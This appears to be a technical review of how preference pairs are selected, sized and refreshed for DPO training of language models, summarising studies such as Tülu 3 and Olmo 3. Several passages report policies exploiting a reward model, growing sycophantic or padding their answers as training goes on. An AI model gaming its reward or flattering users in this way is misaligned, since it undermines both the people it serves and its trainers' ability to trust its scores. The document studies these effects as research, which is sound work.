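A developer choosing between datasets needs one number for each. Huang and Goyal proposed the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) in 2025. In outline, it is

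$$\text{DCRM}\approx\frac{\text{reward margin}}{\text{distance between the responses}}$$

The distance reflects how much the two texts differ and how far apart the probabilities the model assigns to them are. A pair with a margin of 2 and a distance of 40 would score 0.05, while a pair with a margin of 3 and a distance of 300 would score 0.01. The measure favors pairs that differ in quality and in little else, which is also the aim of using hard negatives.

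Huang and Goyal compared three common types of preference dataset and found that those with a higher average DCRM generally produced better models. Their pairing method, best-of-$N^2$, scores every combination of the available responses and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. It improved results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. However, the score rises without limit as the distance between the two responses shrinks, and Razin and colleagues found that training on very similar responses can make the chosen one less likely. A high DCRM therefore does not guarantee that a pair is safe to use.

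Qi and colleagues also trained the same model on each full dataset, so their experiments allow whole datasets to be compared. Neither the number of pairs in a dataset nor its value for training a reward model predicted its DPO result. SHP has six times as many pairs as UltraFeedback but gave a slightly lower win rate. Skywork produced the most accurate reward model of the four, with 78.1% on RewardBench, but came third for DPO. The four DPO scores are within a point of each other, so their order is uncertain, but an eight-point difference in reward model accuracy corresponded to no visible difference in the chat scores.

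Such comparisons can't show why one dataset is better, because the datasets differ in prompts, responses and labels at the same time. He et al. changed these parts one at a time. They used Tulu-3-8B-SFT as the policy and collected responses from 17 open models, including the policy. A judge scored each response from 0 to 9. They then added the best setting for each part to a baseline dataset, ending with 14,000 pairs.

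| Change | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Better choice of response pairs | 2.46 |
| Simpler annotation, one response at a time | 1.78 |
| Better choice of prompts | 1.07 |
| All three | 5.31 |

Of the three parts, changing the response pairs produced the largest gain. The best pairs had a margin of 2 or 3 points and a score of at least 8, and they mixed responses from the policy with other responses. The threshold of 8 must refer to the chosen response, because the scale stops at 9 and a margin of at least 2 puts the rejected response at 7 or below. The changes came one after another, so each gain may depend on the earlier changes, and the three parts could rank differently with another starting dataset.

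He and colleagues measured how much the scores of five responses to each prompt, generated by different models, varied. Training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best models, which scored 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained on prompts with higher variance. He and colleagues suggest that low-variance prompts teach finer distinctions. This result is compatible with the preference for a moderate margin, because the best and worst of five responses still differ by about 2.8 points on average if scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1.5. Prompts with several turns of conversation brought no general improvement.

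### Which predictors held up

A filter should first beat a random subset of the same size, because training on less data can help by itself. On TL;DR, Deng and colleagues got a win rate almost ten points higher with 2,000 random pairs than with the full dataset. On the Skywork data, Qi and colleagues got a better score with a random tenth of the pairs than with all of them. Fewer pairs mean fewer updates, and a model trained for too long on noisy preferences may get worse.

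By this standard, the combined margin has the best record. It beat random selection in all seven comparisons that Deng and colleagues report. The reward margin alone and the implicit margin alone each did so in six, failing on different datasets. Alignment potential, which combines the same two signals differently, also beat random selection for two model families. Both ways of combining the signals rank pairs low when the signals strongly disagree, and this may matter more than the exact formula.

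Selective DPO has a weaker record outside the original paper. Pang and colleagues tested it against DPO and their own method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Model and dataset | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (SFT), UltraFeedback | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B (SFT), UltraFeedback | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (SFT), UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
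| Llama-3-8B (SFT), Argilla-7k | 2.9 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 19.5 | 3.3 | 29.5 |

Selective DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the five cases. The score of 3.3 is so low that the run probably failed for a reason other than the choice of pairs. For the first model, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 30.4, compared with 16.8 for DPO, so long answers probably account for much of the disagreement between the two papers. Qi and colleagues also report that Selective DPO did no better than random selection on any of their four datasets. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warn that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues describe the method as using a reward model's uncertainty, which is not part of the original procedure.

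Models of different sizes tend to rank pairs by implicit margin in a similar order. Gao and colleagues found that models of 2B to 9B learned the same pairs early and the same pairs late, and Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between margins from 1B and 3B models. A small model can therefore rank the pairs with little compute. Researchers still disagree about whether to keep the pairs with high or low margins. The answer seems to depend on the dataset's error rate, which a developer can estimate by checking a sample of the lowest-margin pairs by hand.

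Filtered DPO at up to 2.8 billion parameters, He and colleagues' threshold of 8, and Pan and colleagues' experiments are all evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters. A clear but not extreme reward margin also helped in several studies, including Xiao and colleagues' study of samples from a single policy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat benchmarks and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it is a poor basis for filtering data meant to teach mathematics or safety.

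## How many pairs and prompts are needed

Several filters matched or beat a full dataset with only a tenth of its pairs, so more data doesn't always help. Part of the confusion is that "more data" can refer to four different quantities:

| Quantity | Typical value | What increasing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 60,000 | New subjects and kinds of request |
| Pairs per prompt | 1 | More comparisons within one request |
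| Samples per prompt | 5 | A wider choice of responses for each pair |
| Passes over the data | 1 | More updates from the same pairs |

Three of the four determine how long training lasts:

$$\text{updates}=\frac{\text{prompts}\times\text{pairs per prompt}\times\text{passes}}{\text{pairs per batch}}$$

With the typical values and batches of 128 pairs, the policy gets 469 updates. Generating more samples changes which responses go into the pairs, but not the number of updates.

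### Spending 300,000 generations

Suppose a developer can generate 300,000 responses and makes one pair per prompt. The table shows four ways to divide the responses among prompts, assuming as before that the scores for each prompt are normally distributed.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Expected score of the best response | Updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5 | $\mu+1.16\sigma$ | 469 |
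| 15,000 | 20 | $\mu+1.87\sigma$ | 117 |
| 5,000 | 60 | $\mu+2.32\sigma$ | 39 |
| 1,500 | 200 | $\mu+2.75\sigma$ | 12 |

The last row has the best chosen responses, but the policy is trained on only 1,500 prompts. To get 469 updates from them, the developer would need 40 passes over the data or 40 pairs per prompt.

Xiao and colleagues gained a few points by sampling 200 responses per prompt instead of five, but they kept all their prompts, so the larger run needed 40 times as many generations. With a fixed number of generations, sampling 200 responses per prompt would mean giving up 97.5% of the prompts, and their result doesn't show that this tradeoff is worthwhile.

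Theory gives some support for keeping the prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for RLHF, not DPO, that strongly favors more prompts when a new prompt takes as much compute as another response. In practice, another response can take less compute, because the model processes the prompt once and reuses the result. The best number of responses per prompt then grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio between the compute needed to process a prompt and the compute needed to generate a response, so it becomes four times as large when that ratio becomes eight times as large.

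A developer with plenty of suitable prompts should therefore probably start near the top of the table. The bottom row makes more sense if only 1,500 suitable prompts exist or if the task is narrow. Deng and colleagues, for example, improved summaries with only 2,000 pairs.

If people label the pairs, the number of labels they can provide limits the dataset. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that extra responses are cheap compared with human judgments. Labelling every pair among five responses to one prompt takes 10 judgments, which could instead cover one pair for each of 10 prompts.

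### New prompts compared with repeated ones

*Tulu 3* (2024) tested the first two quantities separately. Adding pairs with new prompts clearly improved several benchmark scores. It then varied how many pairs were formed from the four responses to each of the 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which gave datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The average score stayed about the same, but scores on grade-school maths, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt increased.

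The larger datasets also contained different kinds of pairs. Four responses per prompt allow six pairs, so the set of 383,000 contains nearly every possible pair, including many between responses of similar quality. If the scores are normally distributed, pairing the best of four responses with a random one of the other three gives an average score difference of $1.37\sigma$, while using all six pairs gives $1.13\sigma$. The smaller difference may have offset some of the benefit of the extra comparisons.

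Other tests of repeated prompts gave conflicting results. When Khaki and colleagues lowered their score threshold to get five times as many pairs from the same prompts, the AlpacaEval score rose but the MT-Bench score fell slightly. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a tiny test on writing sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs, each with a different prompt, raised chrF, a measure of overlap with the original text, by 0.28. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, DPO did not beat the SFT model with any amount of training tested. Differences this small on so little data are weak evidence by themselves.

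Whether the policy has seen the prompts before may also matter. Tülu 3 compared 100,000 prompts used in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, though the best mixture contained both kinds.

### Scores that peak and then fall

*Olmo 3* reports training on increasing numbers of pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs didn't help or lowered the scores. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to fall.

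So no single dataset size was best for every task. The developers tuned dataset size along with the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They settled on 150,000 pairs for the 7B reasoning model, 200,000 for the 32B reasoning model and 260,000 for the 7B chat model, and trained each model for one pass over the data.

These experiments don't separate the number of pairs from the amount of training. With batches of 128, increasing the pairs from 100,000 to 260,000 also raises the number of updates from about 780 to 2,030. A lower learning rate might let the model use the extra pairs without the loss in chat quality.

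Tülu 3 varied the amount of training on the same data. It trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. Dividing by length makes the values of $\beta$ look large. For a 200-token response, $\beta=5$ acts like 0.025 in ordinary DPO.

| Learning rate | $\beta$ | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 55.7 |
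| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| $1\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |

Two more passes over the data turned a gain of 1.6 points into a loss of 2.3. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its original value, or tripling $\beta$ to keep the policy closer to the reference model, reversed most or all of this drop. The smallest $\beta$ gave by far the worst score.

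### Why too much training hurts

When the policy already ranks a pair correctly, the pair's weight in the gradient is small but never zero, so training keeps increasing the difference in implicit reward, $z$, between the chosen and rejected responses. Once $z$ is large, $e^z$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, if the rest of the gradient stays the same. Doubling the number of updates then adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $z$. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by about 1,000. The extra training moves the policy further from the reference model without changing which response it ranks higher.

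The policy also learns more from flaws in the data as training continues. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that the policy has learned the correct pattern, giving the better response in each pair an implicit reward 2 higher than the worse one. Correctly labelled pairs then have a weight of 0.12 and wrongly labelled ones 0.88, so the wrong labels provide 45% of the total weight, up from 10% at the start. Memorizing them may be one of the easier ways left to reduce the loss. Unintended traits can also build up, as sycophancy did when Blank and colleagues trained on larger random subsets of the Olmo 3 pairs.

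*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that performance fell as the policy moved away from the reference model in experiments with DPO and two related losses, using models of 1B to 6.9B parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that performance on summarization peaked after the models had trained on only 30% to 40% of the data, so the decline can begin before the policy sees any pair twice.

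*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one explanation, that the loss surface flattens as implicit margins grow. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, which falls from 0.25 at the start of training to 0.007 when $z=5$. When the surface is this flat, the loss does little to pull a drifting policy back.

### Tuning dataset size and learning rate together

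Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the right amount of training. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, on 258,622 Olmo 3 pairs, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. Choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss gave an average of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the best result across 11 benchmarks and 1 is the worst.

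Whether DPO helps can depend on the settings. For the 4B model, the best and worst runs were 295 points apart on Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. DPO had improved on the SFT model by 176 points, so the worst run left the model weaker than before DPO.

Mahadik and colleagues didn't vary the size of the Olmo 3 dataset, but they repeated nine of the settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the 8B and 14B models, the best learning rate was $1\times10^{-6}$ on the Olmo 3 pairs and $4\times10^{-6}$ on UltraFeedback. One pass over the smaller UltraFeedback dataset took about a quarter as many updates (469 instead of 2,031), so with four times the learning rate, the models may have needed a similar amount of training in total. The match between the two ratios could be a coincidence, because the datasets also differ in content and in their best $\beta$, and $4\times10^{-6}$ was the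 highest rate tested. Still, the best settings for each dataset were the worst of the nine on the other.

The best amount of training also depended on the benchmark, as it did for Olmo 3. The 8B model did best on the four chat benchmarks with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, and on the seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following with a rate ten times as high.

Short runs can reduce the compute needed for the search. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. However, a checkpoint at 30% isn't equivalent to a complete run on 30% of the pairs, because the learning rate would have fallen to zero by the end of the complete run.

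### Prompt topic and the contrast inside the pair

Adding prompts about a subject doesn't reliably improve a model at that subject. The Olmo 3 developers started with 100,000 pairs spread almost evenly over their prompts, then removed one subject at a time or replaced half of the mixture with pairs from one subject. The table shows some of the results, including scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

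| Prompt mixture | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 | 50.1 |
| Even mixture | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| More code | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 | 51.1 |
| No code | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| More maths | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| No maths | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 | 54.4 |
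| More chat | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| No instruction-following | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 | 50.3 |

Adding code prompts lowered the HumanEval score by 16.8 points but raised the LiveCodeBench score by one point, so the model did not get worse at every kind of programming. Removing the instruction-following prompts lowered HumanEval even more. DPO on the even mixture raised the MATH score by 11 points, and almost all of that gain remained when the mixture contained no maths prompts.

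The developers' explanation is that the topic of a prompt doesn't determine how the two responses differ. If both responses to a coding prompt contain working programs and one has a clearer explanation, the pair trains the model to explain better rather than to program better. A pair about another subject may train the model to reason carefully, which also helps with maths.

Tülu 3's instruction-following data supports this explanation. In one set of nearly 20,000 pairs, the rejected response was written for a version of the prompt in which GPT-4o had relaxed one constraint, so that the response would break the original constraint. These pairs significantly improved IFEval scores. In another set of about 26,000 pairs, the chosen responses had passed a program's check, but the rejected ones did not have to fail it. Adding this set raised the IFEval score by only one point. Extra maths and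 coding pairs, made without such a built-in error, did not improve the scores they were meant to raise.

The Olmo 3 developers could not work out the best proportions from these tests alone. They made nine candidate mixtures by hand, compared them with the even mixture, and kept the one that worked best.

### Is there a scaling law?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a scaling law that predicts the result of training a reward model from the amount of data, tested at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, so the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000. A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted well at all three sizes, and significantly better than linear or square-root growth. Such a curve flattens quickly, as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only 40% between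 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

There doesn't appear to be an equivalent law for DPO that holds across models. Some Olmo 3 scores peaked and then fell, so a curve that only rises can't describe them. A law for DPO would have to account for the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes as well as the number of pairs. The effects of those three settings also vary with model size. On the chat benchmarks, settings that ranked high for Mahadik and colleagues' two smallest models tended to rank low for the three larger ones. They fitted a line to the best learning rate at each size but warn against using it to predict the rate for other models.

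## Renewing the pairs as the model changes

Most of the experiments so far used one fixed set of pairs, in which the rejected responses contain mistakes that some model made before training began. Suppose a policy skips a step in 20% of its calculations, and DPO on its own samples cuts this to 2%. Just as many of the fixed pairs still target skipped steps. The policy may also have started to pad its answers, but none of the rejected responses has that fault.

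*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this gradual mismatch from the one that exists from the start when another model wrote the responses. Chosen responses can also become outdated. *StalePO* (2026) describes translation data collected for earlier systems, in which even the preferred translations are worse overall than the current model's own.

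### The loop and its settings

To keep the pairs up to date, a developer can repeat these steps:

1. Copy the current policy to serve as the generator.
2. Sample two or more responses to each of the next prompts.
3. Score or compare them with a reward model, a judge, a program or a person.
4. Pair a better response with a worse one, and skip prompts where all the responses tie.
5. Train the policy with DPO for $s$ updates.
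6. If desired, copy the policy into the reference model as well, then return to step 1.

| Form of training | Updates between refreshes ($s$) | Pairs per round, 64 per update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline (one-off) | No refresh | The whole dataset |
| Iterative | A full pass, often hundreds of updates | Thousands |
| Semi-online | About 5 to 100 | 320 to 6,400 |
| Online | 1 | 64 |

Updating the reference model sets every log-ratio back to zero, so all pairs start again at a weight of 0.5. It also lets the policy move further from where it began. Each round that reaches its ideal policy reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if the rewards stay the same, then after $k$ rounds

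$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore have the same ideal result as one round at $\beta\approx0.033$. With a fixed reference model, the ideal policy stays the same however many rounds there are.

### From no refresh to a refresh at every update

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics, they used NuminaMath problems, checked each final answer with a program, and paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and paired the best response with the worst according to the reward model Athene-RM-8B.

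The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-controlled win rate. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
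| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On math problems, refreshing the pairs every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The differences between the refreshed runs are within about one standard error, which is over a point on Math500 and about five on AMC23. The interval mattered more on open-ended requests, where training with a refresh every 100 updates was too unstable. Refreshing every 10 updates nearly matched online training on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 7 points on Arena-Hard.

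The gap between offline and refreshed training has more than one possible cause. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model in the refreshed runs but not in the offline one. They kept it fixed in all the open-ended runs, so the large gains there must have come from the new responses. But the open-ended setup was unusually favorable to refreshing the pairs. Training used 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, drawn from a set of 1,000, so each prompt was used almost 50 times, and the offline model was still learning from the starting model's responses at the end. A single pass over many prompts would probably produce a smaller gap.

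Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did not help, and neither did adding an SFT term on the chosen response. Fresh pairs also did not protect skills that the prompts left out. Online training on WildChat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on WildChat and math prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

### One refresh with the same number of labels

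In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) held the number of pairs constant, which separates the effect of fresh data from the effect of extra data. They trained Gemma-2B on about 10,000 pairs per task, and their setups differed only in when the policy generated the pairs and whether the reference model changed. The table gives the win rate against human-written text, averaged over three runs.

| When the policy wrote the responses | Reference model | TL;DR summaries | Helpfulness |
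|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 38.8 | 66.2 |
| All before training | Fixed | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Half before training, half midway | Updated once | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| At every update | Fixed | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| At every update | Updated every time | 89.5 | 93.5 |

On summaries, fresh responses alone added 5.2 points, and also updating the reference model added another 12.3. A stronger but fixed reference model did not give the same benefit, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the reference model should stay close to the generator. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also recommends updating both the responses and the reference model, because doing so moves training toward regions that may contain better responses.

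Frequent updates to the reference model made training unstable. Xu and colleagues fixed this by training five sets of small add-on weights and merging them. Their scores may overstate how well online training works, because they used the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results.

In mathematics, by contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell when they left the reference model fixed during online training. The starting model's shorter answers were more often correct, which may have led the policy to keep shortening its answers. A larger value of epsilon, a stabilizing constant in the Adam optimizer, reduced sudden failures.

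### Online AI feedback and self-rewarding models

Guo and colleagues ran an early version of the fully online loop. At every update, a small PaLM 2 model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger PaLM 2 model compared them in both orders. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time, with ties for the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 59% and 20%.

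Offline DPO's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, the offline model had trained on nearly 450,000 pairs by then, so it had probably seen the same ones several times. The offline pairs also had human labels and responses from other models, so the two methods differed in who labelled the pairs and where the responses came from, as well as in the age of the data.

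In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), the policy also acts as the judge. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B to respond to requests and to score responses out of 5. The model then generated four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times. They paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, which gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

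The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. But the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. The model also became a slightly better judge, matching human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. The loop improved chat but not reasoning, as accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

Later work has made self-judging look less necessary. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues got better results with a separate 13B judge than with an 8B model judging itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking, which Meta-Rewarding addresses by training the judge too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop whose only reward is the model's own log-probability. Such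 a loop reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability, with no outside check on confident mistakes.

### The quality gap shrinks

As the policy improves, its worst samples improve along with its best. Wang and colleagues tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B over four self-rewarding rounds. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more alike. Wang and colleagues prove that as those representations converge, the difference between the two responses' gradients shrinks toward zero, so the model learns less from the pairs.

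A smaller gap also makes labels less reliable. Suppose two responses differ by 2 points and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge then ranks them wrongly about 8% of the time, which leaves 84% of the training signal. If the gap shrinks to a ninth of that size, the error rate rises to 44% and only 12% of the signal remains.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to use the starting model again as a source of rejected responses. For each prompt, the current and starting models write seven responses each. The best of the current model's seven becomes the chosen response, and the worst of all 14 becomes the rejected one. They then train a temporary "future" model on these pairs, and its best response replaces the chosen one if it scores higher. The table gives length-controlled win rates; the rate before DPO was 8.7.

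| Pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the current model | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Rejected responses also from the starting model | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

Taking the worst of 14 responses instead of seven lowers the rejected score by itself. In the first round, the starting and current models are identical, so the 1.1-point difference reflects only the larger pool and chance. By the fourth round the difference is 5.8 points, which suggests that the older responses helped. Adding the future model gave 27.9 after two rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. The full method improved the win rate by 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 3.1 for Llama-3.1-70B.

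This remedy reuses mistakes that the policy may have stopped making. It worked over a few rounds, but after many more the old responses could become too easy to reject. When Wang and colleagues renewed only the rejected responses and kept the dataset's answers as the chosen ones, four rounds of training raised the win rate only from 8.7% to 8.9%, which fits the earlier argument that this setup is close to SFT.

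### The reward model falls behind

A reward model trained on early responses may score later ones poorly because they look different. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports this problem in a chat system that its developers updated repeatedly. Reward models trained on earlier batches of preferences predicted later batches with only 55% to 60% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), and with 50% to 55% accuracy for preferences from interactive chats. Retraining on each new batch raised accuracy on the combined non-interactive data from 65.2% to 74.6%.

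Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested remedies for overoptimisation over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so their results are indirect evidence about DPO. Each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled new responses in place of human judges, and a much smaller reward model learned from those labels.

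With one round of labels, the policy eventually exploited the small model so much that the policy's true score became negative. Retraining the small model each round greatly reduced the problem, and using labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting each round from the SFT model was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, which often could not recover once it had learned to exploit the reward. The drawback of restarting for DPO is that responses from the latest policy are no longer fully on-policy for the SFT model.

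### Answers get longer and more alike

Any bias in the scorer can build up because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. In Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs, the reward model favored long answers and the policy's answers grew longer. They divided the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep, but this does not change the training pairs. Guo and colleagues instead changed the labels by telling the judge to prefer shorter responses. The average response fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the responses were still better than the SFT model's.

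Loss of variety is harder to fix. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that a chat model lost most of its variety of meaning at the DPO stage, so this can happen without repeated rounds, but they can make it worse. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy starts by writing each equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO policy favors A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. If the developer then makes this policy the new reference model and runs a second round, the ratio becomes about 3,300 to 1, which nearly eliminates B even though 40% of people prefer it.

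Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this kind of collapse can occur in IPO, a close relative of DPO, and extend the analysis to DPO. If preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, the policy can instead swing back and forth indefinitely. Their analysis supports mixing in off-policy responses and updating the reference model less aggressively. An even mixture of on-policy and off-policy data also did best in Li and Khashabi's one-off comparison, though they measured win rates, not diversity over many rounds.

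When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, the policy's next-token probabilities became concentrated on very few tokens. They tried a more direct remedy, adding a term to the loss that rewards spread-out probabilities, but could not keep the spread stable throughout training.

### When one refresh is enough

Refreshing the pairs need not require more responses, because the policy can generate half of them at the start and half midway through training. The extra work comes from stopping to generate and label again. Pan and colleagues point out that online methods need a judge or annotator throughout training. If people label the pairs, a refresh requires a second round of annotation. If a program or reward model labels them, the main concern is keeping the generation hardware busy, and a larger $s$ helps because the generator can work on many batches in parallel.

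In Xu and colleagues' experiment, refreshing the pairs once gained 8.2 points on summaries and 6.9 on helpfulness, compared with 17.5 and 11.3 for the most frequent refreshing. That makes a single refresh a good option when people do the labelling. It also suits a weak policy that first trains on another model's responses. Zephyr, for example, gained 12.5 points from an on-policy round after training on UltraFeedback.

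With automatic labels, a few more refreshes are usually practical. Refreshing every 100 updates, as in the mathematics runs, would mean four refreshes in the typical 469-update run described earlier. Further full rounds tend to help less. Wolf and colleagues' gains levelled off after three rounds, and the fourth self-rewarding round raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.4 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 9.4 to 8.8.

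## How complete training recipes build their pairs

Most of the experiments described so far changed one choice at a time, but the developers of a full model have to choose the generators, labels, pairing rule, dataset size and filters together. Each recipe in this section trains on one fixed set of pairs. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow this with reinforcement learning, which samples new responses.

### Tülu 3: strong generators and a strong judge

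Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in 2024, extended the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 22, answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated each answer on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The developers averaged each answer's four ratings, then used the highest-rated answer as the chosen response and a random lower-rated one as the rejected response.

The dataset for Tülu's 8B model has 271,409 pairs. In 19,444 of them (7%), one response came from Tülu's SFT model and the other from a different model. When the developers compared datasets built on the same prompts, including such pairs gave a better average score than using only other models' responses. The 7% is close to the 10% that was enough in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

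The choice of judge made little difference. The developers had five models label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 56.9 with the cheaper GPT-4o Mini's, and 56.6, the lowest of the five, with Llama 3.1 70B's.

New responses probably mattered more. The developers kept the prompts from three existing datasets but replaced the responses and labels, and models trained on the new versions performed better. Tülu's full mixture also beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. The developers suspect that UltraFeedback helped the larger model less because weaker models wrote most of its responses.

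Mixtures were hard to compare fairly because their ranking could change with the learning rate. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, an early mixture gave the 70B model an average of 72.7 and the final mixture gave it 71.1. At $2\times10^{-7}$, the early mixture gave 71.2 and the final one 74.4. A developer who tested both only at the higher rate would have kept the early mixture, even though its best average was 1.7 points below the final mixture's.

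### Olmo 3: when every generator is good

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, the developers first updated this pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and changing the pool of generators. The resulting data did no better than the older preference data from OLMo 2. They suspect that nearly all the new generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed in any useful way.

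To widen the gap, they ensured that the judge always saw some responses from weaker models, and they used the worst response as the rejected one. With four responses per prompt and normally distributed scores, pairing the best response with the worst instead of a random other response widens the average gap by half, from $1.37\sigma$ to $2.06\sigma$.

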